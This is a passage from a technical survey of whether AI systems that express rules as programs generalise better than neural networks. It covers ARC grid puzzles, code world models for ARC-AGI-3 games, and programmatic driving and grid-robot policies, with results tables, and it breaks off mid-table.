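A network can also take the example pairs and the new grid as input and output the colours of the answer directly, without writing a program. Li and colleagues call this transduction, and they use "induction" for writing a program. They compared the two methods, keeping as much else the same as possible.

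Both learners started from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 language model and trained on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles. One learned to output the program for each puzzle, and the other the answer grid. To make the puzzles, the researchers first wrote programs by hand for 100 ARC puzzles, each with an English description and a routine that generates suitable input grids. Larger language models then recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code for them, and running the code produced the grids.

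For each of 400 test puzzles, the induction network generated 2,048 programs, and the system picked one at random from those that reproduced the examples. A combined system used such a program if there was one and otherwise used the transduction network's answer.

| Model that wrote the puzzle descriptions | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
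| GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |

Neither induction nor transduction won both times, and they solved different puzzles. The combined system can solve a puzzle only if at least one of its parts does, so with GPT-4's descriptions the two can have solved at most about 7.5% of the puzzles in common. To check that the difference wasn't luck, Li and colleagues retrained the networks from different random starts. Two induction networks tended to solve the same puzzles, as did two transduction networks, but the overlap between the two types stayed low.

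Induction did better on puzzles that needed exact computation, such as counting, or several concepts combined. Transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Such judgements are awkward to write as code because a programmer would have to decide exactly what "more horizontal" means for every odd shape.

The comparison is the cleanest of its kind, but it doesn't control for everything. The induction network was trained on each rule written out as code, while the transduction network was trained only on the rule's results. At test time, induction could also check thousands of candidate programs against the examples, and transduction had no comparable check. One could count this check as a benefit of expressing rules as programs, because a program can be run on the examples, but it requires enough computing time.

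When Li and colleagues expanded the training set to 400,000 puzzles and the search to 20,000 programs per puzzle, induction solved 38% of the test puzzles. In a version for the ARC competition that used less computation, with only a few hundred programs per puzzle, it solved 14% of the same test puzzles and 4% of the competition's private ones. Transduction scored 29% in the full version, and two additions raised this to 43%. One was test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on the test puzzles' own examples, treating one pair at a time as a pretend test. The other was to answer recoloured and flipped copies of each puzzle and prefer the most common answer. Combining the improved network with induction gave 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%.

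*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries in that year's competition that used only one of the two approaches scored around 40%, and that every top entry combined both.

About 9% of the programs that fitted a puzzle's examples gave the wrong answer on its test grid. One of them coloured a shape yellow, green, red or orange depending on how many cells it had, which happened to fit the examples. For roughly half of that 9%, most of the other fitting programs gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have removed the error. The share of programs that would fail on some grid is probably higher than 9%, because a single test grid can't expose faults like the fixed three-by-three loop.

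Li and colleagues also ask whether training on 400,000 puzzles is cheating on a test of learning from few examples. They answer that the real data are the 160 programs people wrote by hand, and that the rest are "remixes", comparable to the tasks DreamCoder generates. This is only partly convincing, because DreamCoder makes its extra tasks from its own library, whereas GPT-4 supplied ideas for the remixes. GPT-4's richer descriptions raised induction's score from 11% to 19%. Another 100,000 of the puzzles came from a separate hand-written collection, and only the transduction network trained on those.

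### What the 2026 systems had besides programs

Scores have risen a lot since then, and many of the best systems write programs. Judging whether the programs explain the gains requires looking at what else those systems had.

Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, runs an evolutionary search for programs that describe the example grids as compactly as possible. Hand-written routines that look for familiar patterns guide the search, and the system contains no neural network. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. MindsAI, an elaborate neural system that came third in the 2025 competition, scored 12.64% on private puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)). Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won that competition with 24.03%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so AlexNot seems to have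 solved puzzles that NVARC missed.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes a small transformer that writes no programs and has no pretraining on text or code. The model trained from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles and recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of them. The training data included the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

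Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, achieve by far the highest of these scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. For each puzzle, several agents independently build and test programs, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

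| System | Output | Earlier data and knowledge | Computing | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | programs | hand-written pattern detectors | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle | 13.33% |
| The transformer of mvakde | answers | about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, for training and all answers | 7% |
| The agents of Frieder | programs, then revised answers | a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights, and further training | 12 hours on four graphics processors | 87.22% |

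AlexNot and the coding agents both search for programs, so the program form can't explain the 74-point gap between their scores. The agents had a proposer with vast pretraining. If their 12 hours covered the competition's 240 hidden puzzles, they also had about 12 minutes of graphics processor time per puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component.

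The influence of the model that proposes programs is clearer when the method stays the same. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly improves candidate programs. The procedure scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer and 34% with open-weight models.

Systems that write no programs have also done well on the older puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats each grid as an image and trains a vision transformer, a standard image network, from scratch on ARC data alone. With test-time training, the transformer scores 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, more than the combined system of 2024. Yet *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2025) found that an ordinary vision transformer fails on most ARC puzzles even with a million training examples for each.

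Much of the difference probably lies in how the network receives the grid. When mvakde replaced a position code that reflects the grids' layout with one that only numbers the cells in a line, the score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 44% to 24%. Removing a learned label for each puzzle had the same effect. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, it scored 20%, so more than half of its success came from what it learned on other puzzles. A good position code is help that the designer builds in, like the minimum in the graph networks.

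Explicit rules may not have to be code. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes a solver that replaced Python programs with instructions in English. A language model writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle, and if none is perfect, it revises the best ones for up to ten more attempts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists this solver at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly ahead of a DreamCoder-inspired program writer at 77.1% and 26.0%. As with code, the solver can try English instructions on the examples and reject those that fail. A language model has to carry them out, so they aren't executed exactly, but that evidently did little harm on grids this small.

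Symbolica (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it ran the same language models on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with and without an agent that runs code.

| Model | Written reasoning only | Agent that runs code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% |

Code helped every model, the weakest one most. But the agent could also start other agents to explore several hypotheses at once, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts and computing time.

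Another difficulty is that the answers to public puzzles are on the internet. mvakde argues that this makes language models' scores on them worthless, and that companies raise the scores by training on artificial ARC-like puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, with a best score of 91.25%. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because entries run offline on hidden puzzles, but heavy training on similar puzzles might. mvakde sees evidence of such training in the collapse of language models' scores when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, as if they had learned to solve the old puzzles and not to reason in general. That inference is shaky because the new puzzles are also harder, and the small transformer's score fell too, from 44% to 7%.

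### Tasks made from code

ARC's designers give every puzzle a rule that people can state, so a program learner can assume that a rule exists. *Measuring few-shot extrapolation with program induction*, a 2020 benchmark, goes further and takes its tasks from code. It extracts small fragments from human-written programming competition entries, runs them in a C++ interpreter, and records their inputs and outputs. A learner sees a few of these pairs and has to predict the outputs for other inputs.

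The benchmark addresses two groups of researchers. One trains networks on many small tasks so that they can learn a new one quickly, but its popular tests require little adaptation to each task and little extrapolation. The other works on program learning. Because a fragment of code generates each task, the true rule can always be written as a short program. A good score would therefore show that a learner can find such programs, but it would not be evidence that tasks outside the benchmark have them.

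### How people learn list rules

People also learn rules from a few examples, and Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, measured how many they need. They gave 389 people rules much like the one in the add-one-and-reverse task. On each of 11 trials per rule, a participant saw an input list, typed a predicted output, and then saw the correct answer. Earlier answers stayed on the screen. The analysis covers 100 rules, with about 16 people for each.

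People got 52% of the lists exactly right. That includes the first prediction for each rule, which they made before seeing any examples, so even an excellent learner could hardly exceed 91%. Averages for individual rules ranged from 4% to 87%. Nearly everyone learned to turn [1 3 9 7] into [1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7] within three examples. A harder rule takes the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so [7 9 0 2 6 8 3 4 6] becomes [0 9 7 4 6 3]. About half of the participants never learned it, and most of the others needed three to five examples. Programming experience made little difference, with averages of 49% for people with none and 53% for those with a lot.

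Rule and colleagues then gave the same examples to six program learners. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote Python. The others used nearly the same small language of basic list operations, which had no `map` or `fold`.

| Learner | How it looks for programs | Effort per prediction | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPL | random changes to programs that build other programs | 500,000 steps | similar |
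| Fleet | random changes to programs, mostly keeping improvements | 500,000 steps | similar |
| Codex | a language model's most likely answer | one attempt | near the bottom quarter |
| Enumerate | shorter programs first | over 1 million steps | bottom quarter |
| Metagol | logical proofs | over 1 billion steps | bottom quarter |
| RobustFill | a network's proposals | about 10,000 steps | bottom quarter |

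Unlike Fleet, MPL, the learner that Rule and colleagues propose, has operations that turn examples into programs. For the doubling rule, it starts with a program that only stores the examples. It then splits a stored example into steps: the output for [1 3 9 7] is 1 1 followed by the output for [3 9 7], and the output for [3 9 7] is 3 3 followed by the output for [9 7]. Finally, it lines up these statements and puts a variable wherever they differ, which gives the general rule that the output for any list is its first number twice, followed by the output for the rest.

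This makes the search much shorter. With 5,000 steps per prediction instead of 500,000, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many. MPL stayed within the range of human performance even with 20 steps. Such a short search matters for the comparison with people, because three-quarters of their responses took less than 30 seconds. That allows only 30 to 60 steps if a step of thought takes half a second to a second.

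The experiment provides little evidence about how learning programs compares with learning weights, since RobustFill and Codex contain networks but also write programs. It shows how much learners can differ when they have the same examples and almost the same language. The choice of rules also helped MPL somewhat, because most of them suit the kinds of reasoning built into it. MPL can fail completely on rules that its operations don't fit. It made no correct predictions on 12 of the 100 rules, and all 12 need recursion. One of them was reversing a list, which people got right well over half the time.

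## Does a world model written as code need less experience?

A code world model is a program that takes the current state of an agent's environment and an action, and computes the next state. Testing one takes less interaction with the environment than testing a program that controls the agent, such as the Karel programs. If an agent has recorded 50 actions and the result of each, it can check a thousand candidate models against that record without acting again.

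An agent that uses one works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and records each action with the states before and after it.
2. A language model writes a program that predicts the next state.
3. The agent runs the program on every recorded action and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. If any prediction is wrong, the language model sees the mismatch and revises the program.
5. Once the program reproduces the whole record, a planner tries out sequences of actions inside it, and the agent carries out one that should reach the goal. If the real result differs from the prediction, the agent goes back to step 4.

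Steps 2 to 4, and the planning in step 5, take computing time but no new experience.

### A key, a door and a box

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) describe an early system of this kind in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. They tested WorldCoder on small grid games, with GPT-4 writing the programs in Python. In one game, the agent has to pick up a box behind a locked door, and the key is on the agent's side of the door.

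The agent started with random actions and only managed to turn around. GPT-4's first program therefore changed the agent's direction when it turned and did nothing for any other action. This program was short and fitted the whole record, but no plan made with it could reach the box. To rule out such programs, Tang and colleagues also require that some sequence of actions earn a reward in the program, which they call optimism under uncertainty. GPT-4 then had to include guesses in its program about what the other actions might do, and the agent tested those guesses by acting on them.

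| The program's guess | What the agent tried | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only walls block the way | walking through the locked door | locked doors block the way too |
| The agent picks up a key by standing on it | walking onto the key | keys block the way, and the agent picks them up from the next square |
| The agent can carry two things | picking up the box while holding the key | the agent must drop the key first |

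The agent learned a correct model of this game in at most 100 actions. Without the optimism requirement it failed.

The final program also wrongly treats lava as a solid obstacle. In MiniGrid, the collection the game comes from, an agent can step onto lava, which ends the game. This game has no lava, so no recorded action tested the rule, and replaying the record can't catch the error.

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on the number of actions for games without randomness. An optimistic plan either reaches the goal or runs into a wrong prediction. Since a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, this takes at most |S| actions, where |S| is the number of states. Each wrong prediction rules out programs that the earlier data allowed. If at most K observations can each rule out a program that the others leave in, the agent needs no more than

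|S| × (K + 1)

actions. With 64 states and K = 10, that is 704. The proof assumes that the learner can always find an optimistic program that fits the record, so it ignores the cost of the search.

### Fifty actions or a million

WorldCoder also learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It built its model from the first 50 actions, and the same code worked on levels with more boxes. Tang and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, which trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. PPO took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. It needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps on most of the MiniGrid games, and hadn't solved the game with the key and the box after 300 million.

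The difference is very large, but much of it probably comes from GPT-4's pretraining. Sokoban dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues say that GPT-4 almost surely knew the game already, while PPO's network started with random weights. When they tested GPT-4 without a world model, asking it to reason about each move, it solved only 15% of basic levels, so knowing the rules was not enough to play well. But this version of GPT-4 also had no planner, so it may have failed because it planned badly, not because it lacked a program of the rules. According to AI Paper Reviewer, which publishes machine-written summaries, the final version of the paper adds a Sokoban variant with teleport gates, and WorldCoder learned that too. GPT-4 is less likely to have known those rules in advance.

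Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) compared WorldCoder with OPINE-World, another system that writes its world model in Python. Both ran with the same small language model, GPT-6 Luna. On the four MiniGrid games that both solved, WorldCoder's first attempt took 2.1 to 3.9 times as many actions as the best possible solution, while OPINE-World's took 1.0 to 1.7 times as many. Both systems used code, so OPINE-World's saving must have come from how it explored and planned.

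In this test, WorldCoder failed on the game with the key and the box because its planner found no solution within 24 hours of computing. It never mastered three-box Sokoban either, for the same reason. Even with a correct program of the rules, the agent still has to search for a way to win.

### Exact predictions over twenty steps

Planning far ahead requires predictions that stay correct over many steps. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) measured this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using three small simulated worlds: a software project, an orchard and a hospital triage queue. A few numbers describe the state of each world. In the software project, for example, the number of bugs rises at certain steps by a quarter of the project's "debt", rounded down.

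A language model with 7 billion weights read the rules in plain words and wrote a program for each world. The programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. When the model used the same rules to predict each next state itself, none of its 24 runs was exact. Its first mistake came on average at step 1.4 in the software project, step 2.0 in the triage queue and step 11.2 in the orchard. With numbers ten times outside the usual range, the program for the software project was right every time and the language model was right 40% of the time. A small neural network trained on 10,000 recorded steps got none of its out-of-range tests exactly right.

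Comparing the program with the language model is informative because the same model had the same rules in both cases. When writing the program, it had to get the rule about bugs right only once, whereas when predicting step by step, it could get the rule wrong at every step. A stronger language model would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The comparison with the trained network is weak evidence about whether code needs less experience, because the network had to work out the rules from data, while the model that wrote the program could read them.

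Verification here also doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program as verified if it runs and never breaks certain declared conditions. When a weaker model with 3 billion weights wrote the programs, all of them passed this check, but none handled every case correctly.

A correct program can also replace experience by generating practice data for a network. Schwoebel and colleagues trained language models on simulated diagnosis problems from 60 medical specialties and tested them on 20 others. The smallest model improved from 37% to 66%, while the largest gained only three points, which could be chance. In a related test, replacing the correct diagnoses with plausible wrong ones removed the gain.

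Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds whose state people can write down as symbols, such as stock levels, prices or positions. They don't claim that code should replace learned models in worlds that the agent sees only as images.

### A test that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles, measures experience directly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In one game, clicking a tile changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and nearby squares show which colours the tiles should have. On a later level, a click also changes the tile above. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so there are 4,096 places to click.

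The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions taken on each completed level with the number people needed the first time they played. Unfinished levels score zero. A perfect score is 100%, but OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average human tester scored 48%.

The score counts only the actions an agent takes in the game. An agent can run its own simulation any number of times, and use anything it learned in pretraining, without lowering its score. The score therefore measures only how much new experience the agent needs.

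The benchmark has 25 public games, which its designers intend as an easier demonstration, and two hidden sets. ARC Prize itself runs the tests on one of the hidden sets, the semi-private set. Most of the results below come from the public games, which developers can study and newer language models may have been trained on.

Progress has been fast. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the best score on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard at the end of June 2026 was 1.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Schema is a harness, the software around a language model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. In July, its developers announced scores of 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. westurner, who quotes the announcement on Hacker News, also quotes a passage about two ways to repair a theory after a failed prediction. One is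 to add exceptions to its rules, as Lorentz did to keep the aether in physics. The other is to change what the theory says exists, as Einstein did by dropping the aether. An agent in an unknown game faces the same choice, because nobody has told it which coloured cells form an object.

### What OPINE-World's experiments separate

OPINE-World scored 84.3% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. It keeps a Python program of the game, notes in plain English, and a table of what each action has done to each type of object. These games contain no randomness, so if the same action on the same type of object has had different results, the program must be missing something. The table gives each combination a priority of

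1 − m/(n + 1),

where n is the number of tries and m is how often the most common result occurred. An untried action gets 1. After ten tries with the same result the priority is 0.09, but if the ten tries split evenly between two results, it is 0.55. The agent can then concentrate on actions that it has rarely tried or doesn't yet understand.

Without this table, the score with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, although the agent still wrote its model as code. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the version without the table discovered 449. Both wrote programs that covered nearly all the effects they had seen. The version without the table did worse because it gathered less useful experience, and writing the model as code did not make up for that.

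Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the program, though in only one game. They gave the language model the same recorded actions each time and varied the structure it had to use. Programs with a flexible structure, which described each object separately but could handle interactions in shared code, best predicted results that weren't in the record. Programs that had to put every rule inside a type of object did worst, since many effects involved several objects and didn't belong to any one of them. The flexible structure also needed the fewest changes when a single rule changed, but it had little advantage when a new level added several rules.

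Other systems that build executable world models have scored much lower with the same language model, GPT-5.5. An earlier agent scored 63.7%, and DreamTeam, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes as six cooperating agents that share an executable model, scored 38.1%.

### Does anything have to run the model?

The agent that scored 63.7% combined several features, which its developer later tested one at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of an agent built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the early model of that name). The first version had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a program of the rules and a planner. The third was regularly prompted to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth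 also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and was given ready-made tools to check this. Each version played each public game once.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and code | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
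| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program did not clearly improve scores, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered them at both effort levels. Simplification helped in three of the four settings, which fits the idea that short rules extrapolate better, but it hurt the weakest agent. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting can damage a model that the agent has only partly worked out. The version with checking scored highest in every setting, though it used about two to three times as many tokens as the text version.

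Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In one game, the version with checking scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, although it scored 85.9% at high effort and other versions scored 90% or more. One such failure lowers the average over 25 games by nearly four points.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the text version and the version with checking completed all 183 levels. The text version took 10,111 actions and the version with checking took 7,758, or 23% fewer. The human baseline is 17,135. So a program that the agent checks against its record reduced the experience needed, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Again, each version played only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games did.

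The text version could also run Python at any time, for example to test a short plan. The experiment therefore measures the value of maintaining a complete simulator, but it doesn't show how an agent without access to code would perform. It also doesn't separate the effect of the exact checks from that of the tools and fixed program layout that came with them.

OPINE-World's results support the same conclusion. When Courtis and colleagues removed the English notes and left only the code, the agent needed more actions per level on the five games they tested. Keeping comments in the code removed part of this increase. Notes can list several possible explanations and the evidence for each, which helps early on, when the agent has seen too little to choose the single rule that a program requires.

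### Memory without a simulator

Some of the largest gains have come from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning. On the public games, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings, neither of which required a program of the game. One passes the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other compresses long histories so that they still fit in the context window.

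OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, showed an even larger effect on the semi-private games, which is stronger evidence because those games are hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between turns.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
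|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At high effort, preserving the reasoning added 45 points with the same model and benchmark. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand, similar to a small DSL, to track the state and plan its moves. These world models resemble ones written as code, but the network apparently followed the rules itself instead of passing them to a separate program. The English instructions that solved static grid puzzles worked in a similar way. Nobody has tested the model without its shorthand, so it's unclear how much the symbolic form helped.

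NVIDIA deliberately left an explicit code world model out of its agent system, AVO, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. In August 2026, with Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games in 6,624 actions, fewer than Rodionov's best version. This shows that near-perfect play is possible without a simulator, but not that leaving it out saves actions, because the two systems used different language models. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test, which used a different harness and a different reasoning setting. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents reports that score for a later system using the same model. With so many systems near 100%, scores on the public games are no longer enough to distinguish the approaches.

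One model can also use rules written by another. Bedi (2026), in *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, had GPT-5.6 play the public games and write manuals for them. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% after learning from the manuals. It needed few actions because GPT-5.6 had already played the games to discover the rules.

### Worlds that are harder to write down

The games in ARC-AGI-3 suit code well because they have no randomness, they are turn-based, and each screen is a grid of exact values, so an agent can tell for certain whether a prediction was right. WorldCoder had even more help, because it received a list of objects with their names and positions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the real world is "messy and continuous", and suggest adding systems that recognise objects in images. Such a system can make mistakes, and a correct program given the wrong state will still make the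 wrong prediction.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines many small programs, instead of writing one large one, to model more complex worlds. But a model must also be accurate and fast enough to plan with. *Code to Control* (2026) compares several systems on the video game Pong, in which the first side to reach 21 points wins. WorldCoder scored −19 and PoE-World −17, so both lost by wide margins. PoE-World did no better than a language model that chose each action directly. The only language-model method with a positive score, +18, used a language model to write a program that controls the paddle, without a world model.

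## Do programs that control an agent generalise because they are programs?

The program that won at Pong is a programmatic policy. A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent observes, and a programmatic policy is one written as code. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups reported that such policies kept working on new race tracks and much larger grids, where neural networks failed. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that much of this difference had causes other than the policies being programs.

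### A program that drives a car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, learned programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. In simplified notation, one program for the accelerator is:

```
if distance from centre line < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - engine speed)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - engine speed)
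             + 48.79 * (previous engine speed - engine speed)
```

The formula is a PID controller, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity near a target. Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. On the centre line, the program sets the acceleration to about 0.16. If the car drifts off the line, the program lowers the target engine speed to 0.40, and the acceleration drops to zero. The program reads only two of the car's 29 sensors.

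To find such programs, Verma and colleagues first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitated it. They restricted the search to a template of if-then choices between PID controllers. Without the template, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap.

The network was faster on the two training tracks, lapping the easier one in 54 seconds against the program's 62. But the programs finished every time on four new tracks, while the network crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. Verma and colleagues noted that the program took "much more conservative actions".

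A larger test gave a less one-sided result. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 programs and 25 networks on each of five tracks and ran them on the other four. Of the 20 combinations of training track and new track, most of the programs finished the new track in 10, and most of the networks did in two. However, in eight of the combinations, most networks couldn't complete even the track they were trained on. In the other 12, most programs finished the new track in five and most networks in two.

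The search for these programs also started from a simple hand-written controller that never crashed on any of the five tracks, so some of the programs' reliability may have come from that controller. It took 313 seconds to complete a lap that the networks drove in 79.

### Larger grids

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used Karel, a language for controlling a robot on a grid. In one task the robot has to climb a staircase to a marker. A short loop solves the task for a staircase of any length by repeating "turn left, move, turn right, move" until the robot reaches the marker.

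The system learned programs on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, then ran them on grids of 100 by 100. On the staircase and maze tasks, the programs scored a perfect 1.00 on both the small and large grids, while no network scored above 0.04 on the large grids.

Some of the networks' low scores are weak evidence about generalisation. One network took the whole grid as input and couldn't accept a larger one, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grids, where it learned nothing useful. Another, a recurrent network with the same local perceptions as the program, scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so it had learned little that could generalise. Other low scores do show a failure to generalise. In the maze, the recurrent network fell from 1.00 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one. A network that could take grids of any size fell from 0.97 to 0.01 in the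 maze, and from 1.00 to −0.20 on the staircase.

The programs didn't always carry over either. In TopOff, the robot has to add a marker wherever it finds one along the bottom row. A small grid has about three markers there on average, and the best program repeated its step exactly three times. The programs' average score fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on the large grid. In Harvester, which requires collecting a marker from every square, the best program was a list of actions with no loops, and the average fell from 0.45 to zero. The language can express a full solution, since Trivedi and colleagues wrote one by hand. But that program is long and has a more complex structure than most programs their system trained on, which made it hard for the search to find.

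### Slower driving and a narrower view

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. A network that learns to go as fast as possible on an easy track has no reason to learn to brake for sharp turns. They tested this by changing the reward for training the network, which at each moment is

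β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. On the centre line, going faster then increases the reward as long as the car points within 45 degrees of the track's direction. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees, so speed pays only when the car is well lined up.

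Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks with β = 0.5 on the easier track and 15 on the harder one. Only 13 of the 30 and 4 of the 15 learned to complete their training track, and the researchers tested those on new tracks.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
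| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

Most of the cautious networks that had learned to drive at all could also drive on new tracks, and on Ruudskogen they were much faster than the program. They read all 29 sensors, so generalising did not depend on reading only two. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the figures for the original reward come from the 2018 experiments, where other details of training may have differed. Rajabpour and colleagues predict that the programs would stop generalising if a search made them fast enough on the training track, but they did not test this.

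In Karel, they changed the network's inputs. They gave a small, simple network the same local perceptions as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot going up the stairs and one going down can have the same local view. The table shows scores on the small grids, then on grids of 100 by 100.

| Task | Programs | Best earlier network, large grid only | Simple network with last action |
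|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them clearly on two more. Neither approach scaled on Harvester.

The small number of possible inputs helps to explain this. The robot can tell whether the way is clear ahead, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker on its square. Combined with its last action, which has five possible values, this gives 2⁴ × 5 = 80 different inputs, however large the grid is. A network that has learned the right response to each input on a small grid may therefore encounter no new inputs on a large one, even though the grid itself is outside the training range. The same is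 true of the programs, which used the same perceptions.

So at least part of the advantage credited to programs came from their slow driving and limited inputs. A designer can give a network both properties, but Rajabpour and colleagues could look at successful programs before deciding what to change in the networks. The program languages supplied these properties without anyone having to work out that they mattered, so a restrictive language can be a useful way to get them, even if they don't depend on code.

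### Getting out of a parking space

The third case they re-examined comes from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020). A car has to leave a space between two parked cars by moving forwards and backwards until it is clear. The policy is a state machine, a program that stays in one mode, such as "forwards and left", until a condition for switching is met. For example, if the car in front is too close, the policy switches to "backwards and right". Because it can repeat these modes any number of times, it can in principle handle spaces that need more manoeuvres than any in training.

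Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units and tested them on tighter gaps of 11 to 12. Each had to solve 100 starting positions in both settings.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
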